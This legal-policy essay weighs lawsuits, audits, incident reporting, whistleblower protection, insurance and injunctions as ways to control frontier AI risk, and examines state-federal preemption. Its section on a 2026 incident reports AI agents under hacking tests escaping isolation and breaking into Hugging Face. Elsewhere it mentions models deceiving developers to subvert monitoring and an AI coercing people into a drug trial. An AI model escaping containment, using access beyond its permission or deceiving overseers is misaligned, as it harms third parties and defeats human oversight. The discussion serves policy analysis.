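It is uncertain how far negligence suits can control AI risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped design Rhode Island's strict liability bill, is a leading advocate of using lawsuits for this purpose, but he expects negligence cases to focus on narrow questions (*The Case for AI Liability*, 2025). When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he thinks courts would ask whether an AI company used established safety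 techniques rather than whether it should have built the model when people knew so little about making it safe.

That is a serious limit, since the established techniques may not be good enough for the most capable models. Strict liability would avoid it, because the company would pay however careful it had been. But neither kind of liability requires a developer to publish its plan, which would let outside researchers criticise it before anything goes wrong.

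### Audits and incident reports

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives outside auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid them to take notes or remove documents. The auditors must report material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer pays them, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

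Discovery goes deeper than an audit in some ways, because lawyers can get internal emails and question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish a company that hides evidence. But lawyers can use discovery only on a company that someone has sued, usually after the harm has happened. An auditor who finds that a developer has been skipping tests may prevent an accident.

AI Frontiers points out that qualified independent auditors are scarce. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the Illinois statute by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Relying on lawsuits instead would not avoid the shortage, because claimants need expert witnesses from the same small group.

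Through discovery, a court can order a developer to hand over records of a model's training and development. Advocates of development rules sometimes underrate this power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* rightly argues that these records are often the only evidence of what caused a harm, and that only developers have them, but it concludes that only regulation of development can deal with many of these harms. The larger difficulties are that a claimant must know enough to sue and that the developer must have kept records.

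Courts can offer almost no substitute for incident reports. LawAI explains that mandatory reporting helps close the gap between what companies and governments know about AI. A lawsuit cannot close that gap for an incident nobody outside the company has heard of, and the threat of damages gives the company a reason to keep quiet. Procedure can weaken that reason a little, since in most states the deadline for suing does not run while a defendant fraudulently conceals the facts, but someone still has to discover the concealment.

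The state reports would not help private claimants much either, because all three states exempt the reports from public records requests and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. The reports are more useful to attorneys general, who can investigate and sue without waiting for an injured person.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is the easiest function for courts to keep, because it already works through lawsuits. An employee fired for reporting a danger sues the company, and the court decides why it dismissed her. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law leaves this protection out. Employees there therefore have to rely on general employment law.

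California's general whistleblower statute covers more employees than SB 53, because it protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a problem may not qualify.

However, a dangerous release can be legal. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. If Congress displaced the state safety duties without replacing them, employees would have fewer violations to report, and California's general statute would protect them less. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that protection less, because it makes breaking a published framework a violation of federal law, and the general statute also covers reports of federal violations.

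### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents obtained limited private data, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

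Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force. It required OpenAI to have and follow a framework that covered the risks of using its models internally, and to send California regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. It did not require OpenAI to isolate its tests in any particular way or to let an outsider inspect how it isolated them. The duty to publish a report with each new model did not help, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

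New York's law would have added little beforehand except more detail in the framework. The Illinois audit might have done more. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were communicating improperly and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. An auditor who examined internal controls could have found that such warnings were not reaching the right people. But a yearly audit could have come several months too early or too late.

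The reporting duties might well have failed in all three states. Their shared definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. This exception arguably applies, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking rather than disobedience.

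LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the laws required a report. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full account, and a court might have read the exception more generously. If he was right, the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference, because both states use California's definition.

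Legislatures can require developers to report incidents before harm occurs. The June 2026 federal draft did not require actual harm before a developer had to report, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, although it left out deceptive models. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and from an inquiry that it allowed. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They focused mostly on one week in July. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

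A court could order OpenAI to produce messages going back to May about the first warnings. Lawyers could question witnesses under oath about whether anyone had proposed stronger isolation, what it would have cost and who turned it down. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general took a first step in August by sending OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. The letter could not force OpenAI to disclose anything, but it would make any later deletion very hard to explain.

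It is less obvious who could sue for damages. Hugging Face has the best private claim, for staff time and the cost of securing its systems, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence when the parties are strangers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic contact is not trespass unless it damages a computer or impairs how it works. A break-in is much more likely than unwanted email to meet that test, but Hugging Face would still have to prove the damage or impairment.

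The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss, and a loss of $5,000 is enough to sue. But the access has to be intentional, and the Act rules out claims for negligent software design. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. California's AB 316 bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but it does not establish that the developer intended the access.

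Hugging Face's users are in a weaker position. According to KQED, it was still unclear in late July whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Even a user whose data the agents had taken could struggle in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages. People who were alarmed by the incident but lost nothing have no claim.

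Suppose such a break-in costs the victim $4 million, the victim recovers all of it, and a developer expects one every two years. The developer then expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. If proper isolation cost $10 million a year, the threat of damages would not persuade the developer to pay for it, even if the same weakness could one day let agents do billions of dollars of harm. A public enforcer can look beyond one victim's losses when judging the danger. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* sets out the coalition's view that the model lacked adequate safeguards, and California has since sued for penalties and court orders.

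### Harm larger than the developer

Lawsuits deter least for the disasters that frontier safety laws mainly aim to prevent, because a developer can lose no more than it is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million, but the developer expects to pay at most $50 million. It also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it can keep the damage below $50 billion. A safety system that limited the damage to $60 billion would reduce the expected harm by $140 million but save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

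Even $50 million is optimistic. After a biological attack, victims would have to prove that the attacker used this developer's model and could not have carried out the attack without it. That could be hard if the attacker is dead or also consulted other models and a textbook. If the chance of proving causation is 50%, the expected payment falls to $25 million. If the case also takes eight years and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected payment is worth about $12 million today, or 6% of the expected harm.

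The largest developers are worth much more than $50 billion and could pay for bigger disasters. But a developer's share price would probably collapse after a disaster caused by its model, just when victims needed the money. Damages provide no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that nobody survives, since there would be no claimant or court. The developer's staff would still want to stay alive, but that does not help if they underestimate the risk or believe that a competitor would take it anyway.

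### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address this problem by making developers pay earlier, while they can. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In one of his examples, an AI system cannot find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The victims can recover damages for their injuries, but the failure also suggests that the developer cannot control what its system will do to reach a goal.

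For the $50 billion developer, $150 million of the expected harm comes from damages larger than it could pay. Suppose the same weakness has a one-in-ten chance of first causing a small accident with $5 million in damages. If a court would add $1.5 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay another $150 million. Together with the $50 million, this would equal the full expected harm, giving the developer the right incentive to fix the weakness.

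State law is one obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct, and California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil would allow them without such proof because he wants to correct incentives, not punish wickedness. A legislature could make that change.

A state could not change the Constitution's limit on the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award 145 times the size of the compensation and added that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The award in the example is 300 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, the court could add only $45 million, which would raise the developer's expected cost by $4.5 million instead of $150 million.

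Supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm that counts is harm to the claimant. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside a lawsuit over a small accident.

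A better way around this limit might be for a state legislature to write a schedule of penalties for near misses, which would also give developers fair warning. In a 1919 case, the Court let railway passengers collect $75 for a 66-cent overcharge because Arkansas had set the range of penalties by statute and the amount was not wholly disproportionate to the offence. Penalties of more than a billion dollars would still face a constitutional challenge, and the outcome is uncertain.

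The practical objections may be harder to answer. To calculate the award, a court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance is one in ten thousand rather than one in a thousand, the right award in the example falls from $1.5 billion to $150 million. Weil argues that liability copes well with disagreement about AI risk, because courts respond to injuries that people have actually suffered, without anyone having to agree on the danger in advance. That is a good argument for ordinary damages, but it does not apply to near misses, where most of the award would depend on harm that did not happen.

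One reply is that regulators make the same kind of guess when they decide how strict a rule should be, and that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero. This is fair, and a rough estimate might well give better incentives than none. But very large awards would also make companies less candid. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in without a legal order, and a company that faced a bill of $1.5 billion might not. Weil's proposal therefore needs a strong reporting duty alongside it. The proposal also assumes that a dangerous weakness will cause a small accident before a large one, and some weaknesses may not.

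### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Insuring the $150 billion that the developer in the example could not pay would cost about $150 million plus the insurer's expenses, so the developer would face the full expected cost of the harm before any accident. An insurer that required test results might also do some of an auditor's work, even if the state had no auditing rule.

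Insurers may refuse to cover AI developers. They have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a price, and some already exclude generative AI from their policies. Supporters of mandatory insurance answer that a developer should not release a model nobody will insure. But insurers also refuse risks that are merely hard to price, so their refusal doesn't show that a model is too dangerous to release, and it would amount to a ban that no legislature had approved.

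A state could start with a smaller amount of coverage that insurers can supply. Congress could copy American nuclear law, under which reactor operators carry private insurance and all contribute to a pool if one plant has a serious accident. A pool would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But the nuclear law caps what the industry must pay, which leaves the largest losses to the public.

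New York and Illinois already have some of the rules they would need to enforce an insurance requirement. Both forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. For now, the statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, which would not stop any release. A state could add a requirement for proof of insurance and a serious penalty. Insurance is not one of the three subjects in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, although a developer could object that proving to a state that it is insured against catastrophic risk is a form of disclosure.

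### Orders before the harm

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is the closest courts come to a power to block a release. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar to protect whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion disaster does not meet that standard, though a regulator could sensibly act on it.

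California's courts apply an easier test when public officials seek an injunction. If a law expressly provides for injunctions and a public body will probably win its case, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, who can rebut the presumption. The state also does not have to post security, which private claimants usually must do to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Few people could cover those losses for a model that earns millions of dollars a day.

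Judges also need to hear about the danger in time. SB 53 lets a developer wait until release to publish its report on a new model, and if the developer has made the model's weights public, no court order can retrieve the copies. In most cases, only people inside the company know enough to act earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until security was stronger, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. SB 53 gave no official the power to order that pause.

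An employee could change this. Suppose a safety researcher calls the California attorney general's office on a Friday and reports that her company will release a model on Wednesday that failed a bioweapons test required by the company's framework. On Monday the attorney general could ask for a temporary order, and a judge who had seen the test results could delay the release for a few weeks to hear from experts. The attorney general could sue because breaking the framework violates SB 53, which arguably makes the release an unlawful business practice. If Congress displaced SB 53, the attorney general would need another legal basis, such as public nuisance or a federal duty to follow the framework.

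## Do liability and procedure produce consistent rules across jurisdictions?

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, but each state decides separately when the developer owes damages. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks Congress should therefore keep the country from splitting into fifty regulatory regimes. He made this argument in AI Frontiers in June 2025, while Congress was debating the ten-year moratorium. Each new state law adds legal work, he wrote, and small laboratories often can't afford the compliance teams that large ones can.

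Frazier was mostly criticising statutes, but his complaint may apply even more to juries. Developers can at least read a statute in advance, whereas jurors decide what was reasonable after they have seen the injury. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group read similar evidence but was told that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent. After an accident, any jury may likewise find a developer negligent for rejecting a safeguard because the accident seemed unlikely.

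Another worry is that large states may end up setting AI rules for the whole country. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He argued that if companies have to follow the most aggressive state's rules everywhere, other states lose the chance to try lighter ones.

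### How much do state rules really differ?

Weil replied to Frazier the same month. He pointed out that courts in every state have kept the basic elements of negligence much the same without a federal order. He also argued that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because it has no list of required precautions that could vary by state.

Weil is right about the elements, but judges who agree on a principle can still disagree about a case. In a 2019 case about pumps and turbines that needed asbestos parts, all the Supreme Court justices considered who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Six thought it was the maker of the finished equipment, and three thought it was the maker of the parts. Weil's point about strict liability also holds fully only if every state adopts strict liability. If Rhode Island did and Connecticut didn't, a developer would owe damages for an accident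 in Rhode Island but not for the same accident in Connecticut.

Thierer's worry fits regulations better than damages. If California banned the sale of models without a certain safeguard, a developer would have to add it or leave the state. Suppose instead that only California's courts would award damages for leaving it out, and that the safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent $50 million of annual harm nationwide, $6 million of it in California. The developer would pay $6 million in damages rather than $20 million for the safeguard. It would add the safeguard only if states with at least 40% of the harm awarded such damages. A single strict state therefore has less power over the national product than Thierer fears, unless its courts add punitive damages or an injunction. But the country also goes without a safeguard that would prevent more harm than it costs.

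Congress has sometimes acted against a single state whose rule was an outlier. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress replaced Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food with a much weaker federal one less than a month after Vermont's took effect. They think such action makes sense when a state's rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard, not merely when it is unusual.

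Disagreement between courts can also be useful. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that lawsuits produce information that regulators need to write good rules. When energy companies began fracking (cracking rock with pressurised fluid to release oil and gas), nobody knew enough about the dangers to design ideal regulations. She sees lawsuits as a way to find out what goes wrong and which remedies work, so a legislature can later put the best remedies into uniform rules.

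Sharkey's essay also quotes a critic, Jim Dempsey, who thinks software security is too urgent for the slow and "often inconsistent" common law. She answers that he overlooks the information lawsuits produce. Her answer is persuasive when court records are public, but much less so when a company settles privately or sends its users to arbitration.

### Which state's law applies?

When a developer in one state injures someone in another, the court first has to decide which state's law applies. Some states, including Virginia, normally use the law of the place where the injury happened. Many others use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. California courts compare the states' interests and try to apply the law of the state whose policy would suffer more if its law were not applied.

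These differences persist in federal court, because federal courts hearing claims under state law must use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, is rewriting its guide to choice of law, but its *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists that work as unfinished.

Claimants are not free to sue in whichever state's courts favor them most. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that people from other states could not sue a drug company in California, because the company was not based there and their injuries had no connection to the state. But claimants can always sue a developer in its home state, which for several leading laboratories is California. The Constitution also requires a state to have a significant connection with a claim before it applies its own law. A judge in a nationwide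 class action may therefore have to apply dozens of states' laws, which is often a reason to refuse to certify the class.

Contracts could settle some of this in advance. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *A Brief Moratorium on State AI Regulation?* describes a proposal by Evangelos Razis and James Cooper for a temporary moratorium, after which courts would honour the choice of law in AI contracts. States would then compete to offer good rules. But a developer choosing the law for millions of consumers might prefer the law that protects them least. A contract's choice of law also cannot bind someone who never signed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, similarly supports letting developers and users divide liability by contract, except liability for harm to third parties.

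### The same accident in four places

Suppose that in 2029 a San Francisco developer sells a repair assistant that examines household appliances through a phone camera. It tells users in Los Angeles, Richmond, Munich and Helsinki to relight boilers that are leaking gas. Each user is burned and has $100,000 or €100,000 in medical costs and lost wages. Each had ignored the smell of gas, and each court finds the user 20% at fault.

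In one version of the story, the developer had skipped a cheap test that would have caught the flaw. In the other, nobody could have discovered the flaw before the accidents. The table assumes that all four courts treat the app as a product, that the European courts do not treat its instructions as mere information, and that Finland enacts its draft law unchanged.

| User's home | Developer skipped a cheap test | Nobody could have found the flaw |
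|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $80,000 | Possibly $80,000 |
| Richmond, Virginia | Nothing in negligence | Nothing in negligence |
| Munich | €80,000 | Nothing |
| Helsinki | €80,000 | €80,000 |

The Richmond user loses because Virginia bars a negligence claim by anyone who was even slightly at fault. Virginia also never adopted strict product liability in tort. She could try a claim for breach of warranty, where her own carelessness matters less, but she would have to persuade the court that the app counts as goods.

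In Los Angeles, the jury may judge the design in hindsight, so the developer may be liable even if its ignorance of the flaw was excusable. The users in Germany and Finland get the same result as each other unless the flaw was undiscoverable, in which case Germany allows the development risk defence but Finland would not.

The table leaves out compensation for pain, which could easily be the largest item in Los Angeles, where a jury sets it. A German judge would compare earlier awards and probably give much less. In Germany and Finland, the loser also usually pays the winner's legal costs, while each side in an American case normally pays its own, so a European with a doubtful claim has another reason not to sue.

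The Richmond user might do better by suing in San Francisco. A Virginia court would apply Virginia law because the boiler burned her there. A California court might decide that Virginia has little interest in protecting a Californian company from a Virginian, and award her $80,000 under California law. Or it might apply the law of the place of injury, as California's Supreme Court did in a 2010 asbestos case. Her compensation could therefore depend on where she sued, which is what critics of state liability law complain about.

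### Can one state decide how everyone's model is trained?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has inferred that, even when Congress has not acted, states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. This limit is known as the dormant Commerce Clause, and the Court's leading recent case on it is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

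The Court upheld the ban. The farmers conceded that it treated producers inside and outside California alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business in other states. The Court rejected that rule because nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders.

The decision protects states less than the result suggests. Six justices thought courts could weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits, even when the benefits are not economic. Justice Barrett and the four justices who dissented in part thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Barrett voted for California because she saw no way to compare money with the moral value of treating pigs well. A court may find it easier to compare the cost of an AI safeguard with the injuries it prevents, so a developer could get further than the farmers did.

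In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Frazier argues against state control of training. An AI lab trains a model over several months and cannot train a separate one for each state, so a state rule on training governs people who never voted for that state's legislators. He admits that the constitutional basis for this objection is unsettled.

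Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* replies to a related argument in the December 2025 executive order. Courts in early internet cases assumed that websites could not tell where their users were, but companies can now locate users and change a service state by state. The essay relies partly on a 2025 decision that let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, although that case was about free speech, not commerce.

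The essay and Frazier are discussing different kinds of rules. A chatbot company can turn on age checks or a crisis line for users in one state, as the essay assumes, but Frazier is right that training is much harder to divide by state. Even so, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross shows that a state law isn't invalid just because it requires costly changes to production in other states.

States face more legal risk when they regulate a transaction that takes place entirely outside their borders. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* notes that a federal appeals court struck down a Maryland law for doing this before the pork decision. Drug makers have since made similar arguments against other states. Law360's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta* reports that in May 2026 California defended a ban on certain out-of-state deals that delay cheaper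 drugs, and warned that losing could endanger many older laws.

By comparison, an ordinary damages award is fairly safe. When a Californian is hurt in California, the state has an obvious interest in compensating her, and the award does not order a Texas laboratory to train its model differently. But a jury may not use punitive damages to punish the laboratory for conduct that was lawful where it happened and unrelated to her injury.

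### What pulls the rules together?

Federal courts can send similar cases to one judge for everything before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Sharkey gives the example of claims that social media harmed young people. The judge compared individual features of the apps with physical products and let claims over missing parental and screen-time controls continue. Her ruling covered a large group of cases, and lawyers suing chatbot companies can cite it. But she still has to apply different states' laws, and she has no power over suits in state courts.

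Shared expert evidence helps courts reach consistent results because the scientific questions are the same in every state. If one judge hears detailed testimony on whether a test could have predicted a model's failure, lawyers elsewhere will reuse it. Courts may still take years to agree. In the litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac, a federal judge excluded the claimants' cancer experts in 2022. A Delaware judge admitted experts in more than 70,000 state cases in 2024, and Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025.

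Insurers could impose a common standard more quickly, since a policy usually covers a company's business in many states. An insurer could require the same tests for every model, regardless of which state's jury might hear a case. For now, though, Verisk's standard wording lets insurers exclude generative AI, so companies lose that coverage as insurers adopt it.

States could also make their rules consistent by passing identical statutes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that any state could adopt. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would create strict liability and forbid forced arbitration. Courts would probably hold that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the arbitration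 ban for most contracts. Legislatures also often amend model bills before passing them, so the statutes might differ between states.

The American Law Institute may matter more in the long run. Its texts do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. In 1965 it endorsed strict liability for defective products, and most states adopted the rule within about twenty years, although Virginia did not. In 1998 it proposed that claimants in design cases should normally have to show a reasonable alternative design, which had a more mixed reception.

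The American Law Institute's (ALI) Council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, and that the Institute is writing principles because there were too few cases to restate. The Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including staff from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, lawyers who represent claimants, and European tort scholars. The judges in charge of the federal and Californian social media cases are also taking part.

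The American Law Institute's project is still at an early stage. Members did not vote on it at their annual meeting in May 2026. The institute scheduled a June meeting for members and advisers to discuss a draft, and another for October 30 on a preliminary draft. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so courts cannot yet rely on them.

The project might also pull states in a different direction from the model bills. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, one of the two professors leading the project, defends negligence as the main basis for developer liability. He would strengthen it with a version of the malfunction rule from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If the Institute took his approach while several states passed the strict liability bill, each effort at uniformity would undermine the other.

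Congress could also write the liability rules itself. The proposed AI LEAD Act would create federal product liability for AI and displace only conflicting state law, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. States could still give people stronger protection. Weil accepts that there is an argument for federal liability rules, and Thierer mentions "tailored liability rules" as something for Congress to consider, so the two agree more about federal rules than about leaving liability to the states.

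### Using a saved power and evading a ban

Companies can fairly object that facing juries in fifty states is no better than facing as many state regulators. If Congress decides that developers need a single set of rules, states that pursue their old aims through the courts might seem to be undoing that decision.

Whether general state law survives preemption depends on what Congress decided. Supporters of preemption have often promised that it would. Thierer told Congress that states would keep their power to deal with harmful uses of AI after the fact, and a commentary in the National Law Review defended the moratorium partly because states could still enforce general consumer protection laws. A state that uses those laws is doing what these supporters said it could do. Thierer's promise is narrower than it first sounds, however, because he separates the use of AI from its development, so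 he might not accept a suit over careless training.

Federal law can override a state's general laws too. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let members of a frequent-flyer programme sue over broken promises but barred their claims under Illinois's general consumer fraud statute. The statute would have let the state influence how airlines sold their services, which Congress had wanted to leave to competition.

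A rule looks like evasion when its main use is to make developers do what the state may no longer order. A negligence suit after an explosion does not look like evasion, because the duty of reasonable care existed long before AI. But if federal law bars states from requiring outside audits, a state rule that presumes developers negligent for refusing one does look like evasion.

The hardest cases are general rules that a state seems to have adopted to get around federal law. Suppose Congress displaces a state's audit law in March. In April the state makes every manufacturer prove that its product did not cause an injury, and the sponsor announces that this will force AI developers to buy audits. The rule covers ladders and cars as well as AI models, and a developer can win without an audit. In a 2019 case about uranium mining, the lead opinion warned judges against searching for state legislators'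 hidden motives. That approach seems right here too, because a sponsor's careless speech should not make a rule invalid in one state when the same rule is valid in another.

European governments have less room for such tactics. The EU treaties bar member states from measures that could endanger the EU's aims, and the product liability directive is a maximum harmonisation measure. Finland may exclude the development risk defence because the directive offers that choice, but Finland could not justify a new presumption of defect merely by calling it procedure.

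The objection is weakest when Congress has put nothing in place of state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that Congress must regulate private conduct and may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field. Deregulation can meet that requirement by giving companies a federal right to act free of state rules, as the airline law did. But if Congress only removes state rules and promises to decide on a policy later, there is little federal policy for a damages suit to undermine.

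### Narrow preemption, revised over time

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress should not try to settle the division of powers between the federal government and the states all at once. The history of electricity regulation shows why. American cities regulated electric power first, and states began to take over in 1907. As power lines grew longer, courts struck down state rules on sales across state borders. In 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales between states and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line well in the 1880s, when a power station had to be within a few miles of its customers.

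Bullock draws four rules from this history. Preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that replaces state law. Congress should displace only fairly narrow kinds of state law that it already understands. If it wants a subject to go unregulated, it should decide that deliberately rather than let it happen through delay. Preemption should leave room for revision, for example by expiring after two years. He thinks even three years may be too long, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

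The FRONTIER Act's three subjects come close to his first two rules, but its ban has no end date. The June 2026 draft would have expired after three years, but it covered model development in general.

Under his approach, some bad state laws would take effect before Congress removed them, as he concedes, and early rules can become hard to change. The approach also depends on Congress returning to the subject regularly, which polarisation makes difficult. An expiry date helps, because the states get their powers back if Congress does nothing.

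Lawsuits can help this process because each case can show Congress which dangers the federal rules have missed. But they fit badly with a two-year limit. A developer might release a carelessly built model during the ban, the injury might come a year later, and the trial three years after that. Congress would need to specify whether the ban permanently protects the developer's conduct or only blocks lawsuits until the ban expires. Otherwise courts would have to decide, and they might well disagree.
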